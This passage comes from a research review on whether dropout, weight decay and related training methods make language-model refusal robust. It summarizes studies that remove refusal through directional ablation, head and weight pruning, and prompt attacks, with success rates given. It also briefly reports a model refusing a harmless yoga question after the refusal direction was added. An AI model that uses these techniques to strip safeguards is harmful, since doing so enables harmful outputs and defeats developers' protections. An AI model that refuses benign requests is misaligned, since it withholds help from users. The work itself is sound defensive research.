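They hypothesize that dropout led the model to store "multiple independent copies" of each fact, all of which an edit has to change. They did not count copies, and they avoided the usual methods for locating a fact in a network because the results depend too much on the input. Other explanations are possible. The models with dropout were also worse at language, and the test mixed edited facts with unrelated ones, so a model that knew less could score lower without being harder to edit.

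If the copies exist, they would explain why the two methods differ. MEND has to change the weights wherever the model stores the fact. ReFT acts on activations, where the outputs of earlier copies have already added up, so the number of copies matters much less. By the same reasoning, dropout could make refusal somewhat harder to remove through weight changes but would not protect it against directional ablation, as theory predicts.

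However, Liu and colleagues trained MEND on all the edits together and ReFT on one concept at a time. If ReFT's task was easy enough for both kinds of model, the ReFT results could have hidden a real difference between them.

Facts are also an imperfect stand-in for refusal. A model trains on a well-known fact many times during pretraining, with dropout active, but learns to refuse mostly in post-training. These edits also installed a new answer, whereas removing refusal only requires stopping an existing behaviour.

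### How much damage networks tolerate after dropout

A more direct way to measure component redundancy is to switch parts off. Early experiments on image classifiers gave seemingly conflicting results on whether dropout helps. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) switched off more and more units and found that dropout gave no protection beyond the fraction of units dropped in training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples, made networks consistently more robust. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) instead switched off one unit at a time. It found that dropping half of the units in one layer during training greatly reduced the largest drop in a class's accuracy that losing any single unit could cause. Dropout also lowered overall accuracy by 2%.

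The two results are compatible if a network learns only as many copies as it needs to withstand the dropout used in training. Suppose any one of n copies is enough and dropout removes each independently with probability p. The probability of losing all of them at once is then pⁿ. At p = 0.1, two copies fail together only 1% of the time, so a third adds little. At p = 0.5, it takes seven copies to bring the failure rate below 1%. On this account, the rate of 0.1 that was common in older language models would have encouraged only a few spare copies, and an attacker who switched off more components than that could still succeed.

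In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, with 16 to 128 hidden units, on simple logic tasks at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They estimated how many features each network was effectively using with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. The number fell steadily as dropout rose, by up to 50%, and narrow networks lost the most. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature took up more neurons, leaving room for fewer features. They present this as exploratory, and accuracy fell too, so some of the lost features may have been ones the network failed to learn.

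If this explanation is right, dropout can harm rare behaviours, because a network short of space would keep backup copies of its most useful features and discard the less useful ones. Refusal in a large model might be either backed up or discarded, although the larger networks in this experiment were less sensitive to dropout.

Two other measurements gave mixed results. In *Shannon observables* (2025), dropout selectively reduced a classifier's "vulnerability", which is roughly how much its information about the right answer depends on irreplaceable neurons. But in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), a network that recognised handwritten digits had a much less distributed representation with dropout than without it. The paper's explanation is that when many neurons are missing, a smaller group must hold everything the prediction needs. A network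 could have several such groups, each sufficient alone, which would make it less distributed by this measure but more redundant.

The early work in language models aimed to save computation. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) summarizes two examples. In 2019 Michel and colleagues showed that most attention heads can be removed with little loss of performance. Fan and colleagues then proposed LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training so that the finished model can run with fewer layers.

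*Don't Drop Dropout* is the largest test since then and gives the clearest evidence that dropout creates component redundancy. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,400 training experiments with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random for each training sequence. Their preferred recipe skips later layers more often than early ones and lowers the rate to zero by the end of training. They then removed layers from the finished models without retraining. The table gives the prediction loss for their largest models (lower is better).

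| Model size | Highest dropout rate | All layers | Every other layer skipped | Last quarter skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

The two 3.9-billion-parameter models are almost equally good with all their layers. With half the layers removed, the model without dropout has a perplexity of about 630, which makes it useless, while the model with dropout has one of about 8.

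The protection depended on which layers were dropped in training. When Elhoushi and colleagues applied dropout only to every other layer, models coped best with skipping scattered layers but gained nothing when the final layers were missing. When dropout increased with depth, models coped well without the final layers but less well when scattered layers were skipped. This supports the theoretical prediction that dropout protects against the loss of whatever it switched off in training. Layer dropout may therefore do little against an attacker who removes individual heads. Elhoushi and colleagues list head and neuron dropout as open questions.

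In Elhoushi and colleagues' schedule, dropout fell to zero by the end of pretraining, yet the models still tolerated missing layers. A developer could therefore use dropout early in pretraining, turn it off, and begin safety training with a network that still has redundant layers. It is unknown whether refusal would also be redundant, because the network might learn it in one place even if the computations it relies on have backups. Elhoushi and colleagues left testing dropout during fine-tuning to future work.

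Prediction loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model can keep a good average while losing something rare. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned GPT-2-XL and Pythia models by removing heads that were redundant on a standard language benchmark. The pruned models did about as well on that benchmark as before, and sometimes better, but reproduced far fewer memorised passages. Removing random heads instead cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy on a word-prediction test from 61% to 20%, so the choice of heads mattered. A head that is redundant for ordinary text may therefore be necessary for rarer behaviour, and researchers have to measure refusal itself to find out whether it survives.

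### Redundancy in models trained without dropout

Language models trained without dropout can also compensate for missing parts. The first signs of such compensation came from GPT-2 Small, which was trained with dropout. In 2022, researchers found that it has "backup heads" that take over a task when the heads that normally do it are switched off, and they guessed that dropout was the reason.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that dropout isn't necessary for later layers to compensate when an earlier one is disrupted. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt and tracked the logit of the model's top answer, which is the score that determines its probability. When they replaced an attention layer in the middle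 of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in that logit.

Some of this compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, the MLP layers accounted for almost all of the compensation.

This distinction affects what self-repair could do for refusal, because an attention layer that takes over is a real backup, whereas an MLP layer that pushes down less is not a second source of the behaviour. For example, suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, which makes it look as if something replaced most of the head's contribution.

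Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. They also identified a third mechanism, which involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left is scaled up. If the head contributed DE directly to the correct token's logit, the logit changes by

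$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It falls by less than half of the head's contribution even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as rough.

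Rescaling would be an unreliable defence for refusal because it amplifies whatever signals are left. It strengthens any refusal signal that other heads are still writing, but if the attacker has removed the main sources of refusal, it strengthens the signals that favour answering instead.

McGrath et al. and Rushing & Nanda therefore show that redundancy doesn't require dropout. Dropout could still add to it, because neither paper compared otherwise identical models with and without dropout. Elhoushi et al. did make that comparison, and their models without dropout failed badly once half their layers were removed. Natural self-repair may compensate for one missing layer but not for many.

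It is unclear why models trained without dropout repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda instead favour the idea that each layer refines a running estimate of the answer. If an early head fails to do a task, the residual stream still shows that the task is needed, and a later head that can do it may then do so. They also note that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this idea.

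*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern that may depend on dropout. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output. When the researchers removed a layer's output, the next layer stopped cancelling it and, most strongly in early layers, wrote something similar in its place.

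The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because both designs include dropout after the attention and MLP stages. That would fit the variance argument from theory, in which dropout penalises components that write signals that other components cancel. But these model families differ in many other ways, and a model whose design includes dropout may have been trained with the rate set to zero. Training the same model with and without dropout would show whether dropout is the cause.

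### Weight decay and the rank of attention matrices

Experiments on weight decay have mostly measured rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. Rank is a better measure of directional redundancy than of spare components. In an attention head, the query-key product determines which tokens the head reads from, and the value-projection product determines what it writes into the residual stream.

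Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, argued that weight decay should lower the rank of the key-query and value-projection matrix products in attention layers, since extra directions raise the weight norm. Their experiments confirmed this, even when the model never saw the same data twice. They also found that low rank can harm language modelling, and that setting weight decay separately for the attention layers can help.

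Newer and larger experiments found a weaker effect at normal settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that rank fell as weight decay rose, but in a model with 1 billion parameters, the query-key and value-projection products both stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay of 0.1. Raising weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product and barely changed that of the value-projection product. In a second model family, the value-projection rank was stable up to 1.0 and collapsed above it, along with the model's performance.

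The value-projection product matters more for directional ablation because its rank limits how many directions a head can write to. At the settings developers normally use, weight decay seems to barely change that rank. This weakens the prediction that weight decay makes refusal easier to remove by compressing it into fewer directions. The prediction could still be right, because a full-rank head could write in a hundred directions and use only one of them for refusal. The finding that stronger weight decay makes categories of text easier to separate along a single direction also favours the prediction.

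There is less evidence on whether weight decay removes spare components. In theory, it should shrink mechanisms that the model doesn't need. But Patrawala and colleagues examined checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open model, and found that layers came to cancel one another despite weight decay. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, visible by 21%, and grew stronger until the end. Weight decay may be too weak in practice to remove everything that looks unnecessary, such as writing a signal and then erasing it. The cancelling may also be useful. Patrawala and colleagues think one layer may write several interpretations of a token and the next may erase the wrong ones, in which case we wouldn't expect weight decay to remove the cancelling.

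## How widely refusal is spread in released dense models

Studies of released chat models measure directly how widely refusal is spread in ordinary models. None of them compares versions of a model that differ in dropout, weight decay or any other regularizer, so any conclusion drawn from them about a regularizer's effect is an inference. The models in this section are all dense, meaning they use all of their parameters on every token.

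### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction carries refusal. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

Every layer and token position gives its own difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, so each model has many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues picked one per model by testing the candidates on held-out prompts. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made the models begin to refuse 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

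Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, but a model might also stop refusing because it no longer understands the request. Adding the direction shows that it is enough to trigger refusal even when the request is harmless.

Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

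Larger models were not clearly better protected. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 80%, 61% and 63% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and between 75% and 79% for three sizes of Qwen. These tests used no system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and with it the success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model was only 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model had lost its trained refusal but could still follow a written instruction. A system prompt does not protect open models, because anyone who has the weights can leave it out. However, studies with and without one can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

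### Removing the signal layer by layer

In July 2026 a researcher replicated this work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested whether refusal depends on one particular layer. The researcher compared three ways of removing refusal on 100 harmful prompts.

| What was removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The strongest layer's direction, at every layer | 97% |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% |
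| Each layer's own direction, except at the strongest layer | 98% |

The refusal signal is present at many layers, and no single layer has the only copy. Leaving the strongest layer out of the ablation made no difference, because its signal passes along the residual stream to the next layer, where the ablation removes it. The copies are also similar enough that one layer's direction worked at all 32. This redundancy gave the model no protection, because extra copies help only if an attack misses some of them, and an attack on the residual stream at every layer misses very little.

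The experiment gives less evidence about where the model produces refusal, because removing the signal from the following layers would have had much the same effect even if one layer had written all of it. Researchers would have to intervene on what each layer writes to find out whether several layers could each produce refusal independently.

The replication covered one model, and the difference between 97% and 98% is a single answer. The researcher scored answers by searching for stock refusal phrases, which made the success rates slightly too low. The researcher then read the remaining "refusals" from the first two methods and found that they were full answers containing words such as "cannot". Every method came so close to 100% that the success rate can't show which removed the most refusal. A finer score, based on how likely the model was to begin a refusal, shows that removing the strongest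 layer's direction everywhere suppressed refusal more thoroughly than removing 32 separate directions. The score ended at −3.67 for that method and at about −1 for the other two.

### More than one direction

A difference of two averages is always a single vector, so the original method could not have found several directions at once. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them with gradient descent. They adjusted a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole families of such vectors, which they call concept cones:

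$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every mixture, with non-negative weights λ_i, of a set of perpendicular directions b_i of length 1, and each mixture should control refusal. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported more dimensions. The cones were imperfect, and their least effective directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions rose.

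In a concept cone, removing any one direction is enough to suppress refusal. This is closer to the opposite of directional redundancy, where the remaining directions would still produce refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions can depend on each other. They then searched for independent directions, which keep their strength at every layer when another is removed, and found several. Each additional direction tended to work less well than the last, though all did better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together kept raising the attack's success rate, so some refusals survived the loss of one direction. This directional redundancy made little difference to an attacker, because it took four independent directions to beat the single direction given by the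 ordinary difference of averages. Combining ordinary directions from different layers brought no gain, which fits the layer-by-layer replication.

A model might also use different directions to refuse different kinds of request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, so the refusal directions overlap a great deal but are clearly distinct.

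Joad and colleagues then removed one direction at a time and counted how many previously refused requests the model now answered. They repeated the test with a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
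| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry explains part of this pattern. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the other's length. Removing one category's direction should therefore have little effect on the other categories. If all 11 directions have that similarity to one another, removing their average still leaves 67% of each. Yet removing the mixed direction made the models answer most of the requests. Apparently, the part the categories share determines whether the model refuses, and the remaining two thirds matter much less.

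Another test by Joad and colleagues supports this reading. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal to a similar level, but the wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that it was not human, and directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals and left 30% to 50% of the refusals in four other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same kind of direction had little effect. They estimated each category's direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, so some of the directions may be noisy.

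Some small models keep refusing after a single direction is removed. An informal comparison of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters used another language model to score the answers. Removing the best direction led to compliance of 80% to 96% in four models, but only 39% in Phi-3 Mini, 21% in Llama 3.2 1B and 15% in Llama 3.2 3B. In a larger test with 500 prompts, removing three directions instead of one raised compliance from 25% to 37% in the 1B model, where removing five was less effective than removing three. In the 3B model, removing five instead of one raised compliance from 26% to 37%. Most refusals remained in both models, and the answers became less coherent as more directions were removed.

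These two models may spread refusal over several directions, or the search may have missed the right one. A missed direction is plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions computed from averages had severe side effects, especially in Qwen 2.5, and their own search could find better ones in the same models. Even if refusal is spread over several directions, the Llama 3.2 models differ from the others in far more than their regularizers. In most models tested so far, extra directions made refusal only slightly harder to remove, because one direction can cover what they share.

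### Which parts produce refusal

Directional ablation removes a signal without showing which parts of the network produced it. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced the refusal direction to its sources in four models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. They removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP stages before those outputs joined the residual stream.

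Between 28% and 48% of the earlier stages were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of removing the direction from the stream. Attention stages supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, while some MLP stages counteracted refusal. Which stages were selected depended somewhat on the search procedure, but 8 to 12 stayed the same when ties were broken at random.

Siu and colleagues then removed the direction only from the stages they had previously left out. The attack success rate was 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B. They take the higher rates as a sign that Mistral and Qwen3 encode refusal more redundantly, but leave open whether architecture, training or size is responsible.

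Qwen3 seems to spread refusal over more stages than Gemma does, but to depend on most of them. It refused less whichever group of stages lost the signal. If two groups could each produce refusal alone, the model would keep refusing when either one lost the signal. The figures therefore don't show component redundancy in the sense of spare copies.

### The dispute over heads and weights

Researchers who look at smaller units disagree about how concentrated refusal is. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how important each weight in two Llama 2 chat models was for refusals and, separately, for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights, chosen because they were important only for refusals, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. In the smaller model, average accuracy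 on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Accuracy fell to about 35% when they removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing those needed for other tasks.

Three percent of a model with 7 billion parameters is still about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues also ranked weights separately within each row of every weight matrix, so their selection could include weights from all over the network. Their result shows that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, but not that those weights belong to a few heads or layers.

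Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, reported that refusal was much more concentrated. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling a single attention head, which holds about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%, though the head could differ between prompts. Disabling the same three heads for every prompt raised the rate to 72%. By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, ranked heads in Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models by how much they attended to the system prompt. Zeroing up to 20 of these heads flipped at most one refusal per model.

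Much of this conflict comes from different ways of disabling a head. Zhou and colleagues used two methods: one flattened the head's attention so that every earlier token got equal weight, and the other shrank the head's output almost to zero. The table shows how much each method raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of prompts, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| What happened to the heads | Same heads for all prompts | Heads chosen for each prompt |
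|---|---|---|
| Attention flattened | 68 and 63 points | 46 and 50 points |
| Output shrunk almost to zero | 2 and 0 points | 22 and 30 points |

A head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream, but its output is a blend of the whole prompt, so later layers receive a misleading signal. Shrinking the head's output is much closer to component ablation, since the signal is missing and other parts of the model may compensate, as they do in ordinary self-repair. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the output of a fixed group of heads, it had almost no effect, which agrees with the result from zeroing 20 heads. The evidence that a few heads are decisive therefore comes mainly from corrupting them, and an attacker who only removes them may achieve little.

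Refusal also seems to have backup features. Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Prakash and others, who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

Studies also disagree partly because researchers choose the heads differently. When Zhou and colleagues flattened attention, the ten heads that mattered most had little overlap with the ten that mattered most when they shrank the output. A head may also attend closely to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to refusal. Information about harm is too widespread to single out the heads that matter. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the heads in the smaller Llama 2 model could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Disabling the most accurate heads was less effective than removing individual weights at eliminating refusal without broader damage.

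Two rankings can select different weights and both find ones that affect refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zeroed rows of weight matrices to make four chat models refuse more. Two ranking methods chose largely different rows, yet both produced refusal of requests involving hate and crime, while zeroing random rows in the same layers did not. Agreement between rankings is also weak evidence of accuracy, since one ranking that barely changed with the amount of data was among the worst at finding rows that mattered. This experiment added refusal instead of removing it, so it is only indirect evidence about backups.

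Prompts also affect how many weights must be removed before a model complies. Wei and colleagues had to remove up to 3% under normal conditions, which included a system prompt, but less than 1% when they dropped the system prompt and added other standard attacks. A study that keeps the system prompt may therefore attribute to the network some durability that comes from the written instructions. Choosing heads separately for each prompt also makes refusal look more fragile, because the researcher can exploit whatever that one refusal depends on.

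Finally, the studies score answers differently and use different models. Zhou and colleagues counted nonsense as a failed attack, and their success rate fell when they disabled more than about three heads because the model began producing nonsense. The studies that found refusal highly concentrated used Llama 2 and a close relative, whereas the null result comes from newer models. No study has run both kinds of ablation, with the same heads and prompts, across all of these models.

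If the null result is due to real backups and not just a poor choice of heads, ordinary models already have considerable component redundancy for refusal. Head dropout would then add less protection against an attacker who switches off a few heads, though it could still help against one who switches off many.

Zhou and colleagues replaced a chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, from before safety training. The hybrid refused nearly as reliably as the original chat model. The attention heads that support refusal therefore seem to acquire most of their function in pretraining, so head dropout might have to be used then to spread that function.

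### Safety pretraining

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of training methods in this literature varies the data. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models whose developers had tried to build safety into pretraining. The models shared an architecture, but each was trained on a different mixture of data. One used raw text, and the others used text filtered for safety. Some of the filtered mixtures also included harmful material rewritten as educational text, tags that mark harmful content, examples of refusals, or all three.

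Agnihotri and colleagues removed one direction from each model and compared its answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after. The models trained on raw or only filtered text lost much of their refusal. The version with rewritten text but no tags or refusal examples initially refused more of the harmful prompts than any other version but lost many of those refusals, so how often a model refuses is a poor guide to how well its refusal survives. Adding either tags or refusal examples to the rewritten text made refusal more durable, and the version that combined all the methods changed the least.

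Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal across the model's representations. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many directions or components carried refusal in each version. A model could also have kept refusing because the ablation removed the wrong direction.

Their description of the method makes this a serious possibility. They centred the harmful and harmless activations separately, each around its own average, and then removed the direction along which the combined activations varied most. Separate centring cancels the difference between the two averages, which is the usual refusal direction. The direction they removed must have overlapped with refusal in the models that were affected, but it could have missed refusal in others. Qwen3 14B lost no refusals in their test, whereas in the informal comparison of small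 models, removing one direction made Qwen3 1.7B comply with about 96% of harmful requests. The models differ in size, but such a large gap could also come from how each study chose its direction.

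## Safety training designed to spread refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether dropout makes refusal harder to remove. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, they fine-tuned four chat models on refusals with attention-head dropout, then switched off heads to see whether the models still refused. Other researchers have tried to spread refusal by removing its direction during training, making refusals longer, or adding noise to activations. Those results are direct evidence about directional ablation but only indirect evidence about ordinary regularizers.

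### Scoring and switching off heads

Huang and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen and Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters and of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Qwen2 has 784 attention heads and the others have 1,024 each. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction r by the method of Arditi and colleagues. For each harmful prompt, they recorded the vector O_h that each head writes into the residual stream at the last token, and scored the head by the length of that vector along r:

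$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

They ranked the heads separately for each of 50 harmful prompts, set the outputs of the top n to zero, and used a safety classifier to evaluate the answers.

Before any extra training, harmful answers became much more common as more heads were removed. After losing 50 heads, about 5% of its total, Llama 3 fully answered a request it had previously refused. The curves stop at around 200 removed heads because the models' answers became too short or incoherent to judge. Qwen's answers deteriorated earlier, with 4% beginning with a claim not to understand the request when 100 heads were removed, rising to 46% with 200 removed. The classifier counts such answers as harmless, so Qwen's curve understates how much refusal the model had lost.

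The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found the important heads mainly in early layers. The score may explain part of the disagreement. It uses the absolute value of the projection, so a head that suppresses refusal can rank as high as one that supports it. It is also computed only on harmful prompts, so a head that writes the same amount along r for every request would score well without carrying any information about harm.

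Huang and colleagues had another reason to spread refusal over more heads. When they disguised harmful requests with known prompt attacks, the combined score of the top eight heads was much lower than for the plain requests. If such attacks work by suppressing a few heads, spreading refusal should help against them too.

### Training with half the heads switched off

For the new training, Huang and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, with each model's own answers as the targets. On harmful examples, each head in every layer had a 50% chance of being switched off, and the researchers doubled the outputs of the remaining heads, as is usual with dropout at this rate. On harmless examples all heads stayed on. The training minimised

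$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{dropout }0.5} + 0.8\,L_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{no dropout}}$$

over ten passes through the data. Huang and colleagues chose a high dropout rate because finished chat models already concentrate refusal in a few heads. They mention in a footnote that rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability, but give no figures.

They then recomputed each model's refusal direction and repeated the ablations. Harmful answers now increased much more gradually as heads were removed, as expected from the theory of head dropout. Seven complete copies of refusal would have been enough to withstand this dropout rate, but an attacker who could remove 200 well-chosen heads should be able to find all seven. The gradual increase therefore suggests that refusal spread more widely, with many heads each supplying a small share of the signal,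 as expected from the variance argument. Alternatively, the score may have missed some of the copies.

The models also resisted prompt attacks far better. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after training.

| Model | Genetic search | Hierarchical genetic search | Optimised suffix | Adaptive random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
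| Llama 3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

General ability changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three models lost between 0.8 and 1.2 points and Qwen2 gained 0.1. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on a test of science questions.

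A model can also score well against attacks by refusing nearly everything, so Huang and colleagues measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful. Three of the four models already refused more than half of these requests before the new training, and the training didn't make that noticeably worse. The rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three, for example from 62.6% to 60.2% in Llama 3.

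### Whether dropout was the cause

Huang and colleagues compared each trained model only with the original. The trained models had received both dropout and extra refusal training, and the paper and its appendices report no model that received the same training without dropout. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training alone.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest substitute for the missing control, because it gave similar models extra refusal training without dropout. In Llama 2, the training cut the success rate of an attack that disguises requests as code from 49% to 0.4%, but raised that of an optimised-suffix attack from 34% to 42%. In Llama 3, the code attack's rate fell from 87% to 59% and the suffix attack's rose from 24% to 62%. Ordinary refusal training can therefore protect a model against one attack while making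 it more vulnerable to another, so it is a less likely explanation for the near-zero success rates of all four of Huang and colleagues' attacks. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different data, attacks and lengths of training.

The training targets are the model's own answers, which is another reason to credit dropout. The model already assigns these answers high probability, so training on them without dropout would produce small errors and small updates. Switching off half the heads makes the answers much harder to produce, and training has to change the weights to restore them. Still, ten passes over 256 examples could make a model more certain of its refusals even without dropout.

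The ablation curves may also be flatter because the models learned to refuse whenever heads were missing. Training dropped heads only on harmful examples, where the right answer was a refusal, so the models could have learned this link. Switching off heads in the test would then trigger refusal, even if only a few heads normally produced it. Researchers could check this by switching off the same heads on harmless requests, but Huang and colleagues do not report that test. This explanation is less likely because the surviving heads' outputs were doubled in training but not in the test, so later layers receive different inputs in the two cases. It also can't explain the resistance to prompt attacks, which leave every head in place.

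Huang and colleagues computed the refusal direction for each trained model but didn't test directional ablation or a fine-tuning attack. In theory, dropout should lead many heads to write in the same direction, and nothing in these results suggests otherwise. So the models might keep refusing after losing 100 heads but stop when one direction is removed.

Zhou and colleagues' hybrid models suggested that developers might need to use head dropout during pretraining. If dropout is what flattened the curves in these results, a short fine-tuning run with dropout on a finished model can be enough.

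### Removing the refusal direction at random

Xie and colleagues propose a method called DeepRefusal, which amounts to dropout on a single direction. They compute the refusal direction r̂ once, before training. As the model processes a training example, they switch ablation on in each layer with probability p, and within those layers apply it at each token with probability p. At layer l and token t, the activation h becomes

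$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

where Q_l and M_{l,t} are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At their preferred setting of p = 0.5, training removes the direction at a given layer and token a quarter of the time, and the model has to refuse anyway. Xie and colleagues apply the removal to harmless examples as well, so a missing direction doesn't in itself signal that the model should refuse. Some harmful examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, from which the model has to turn back to a refusal.

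Setting p to zero gives this study a control that the head-dropout study lacks, the same training without any ablation. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3 after Xie and colleagues removed either the original model's refusal direction or one recomputed from the trained model. The last column shows how often the trained model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| p | Original direction removed | Recomputed direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
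|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

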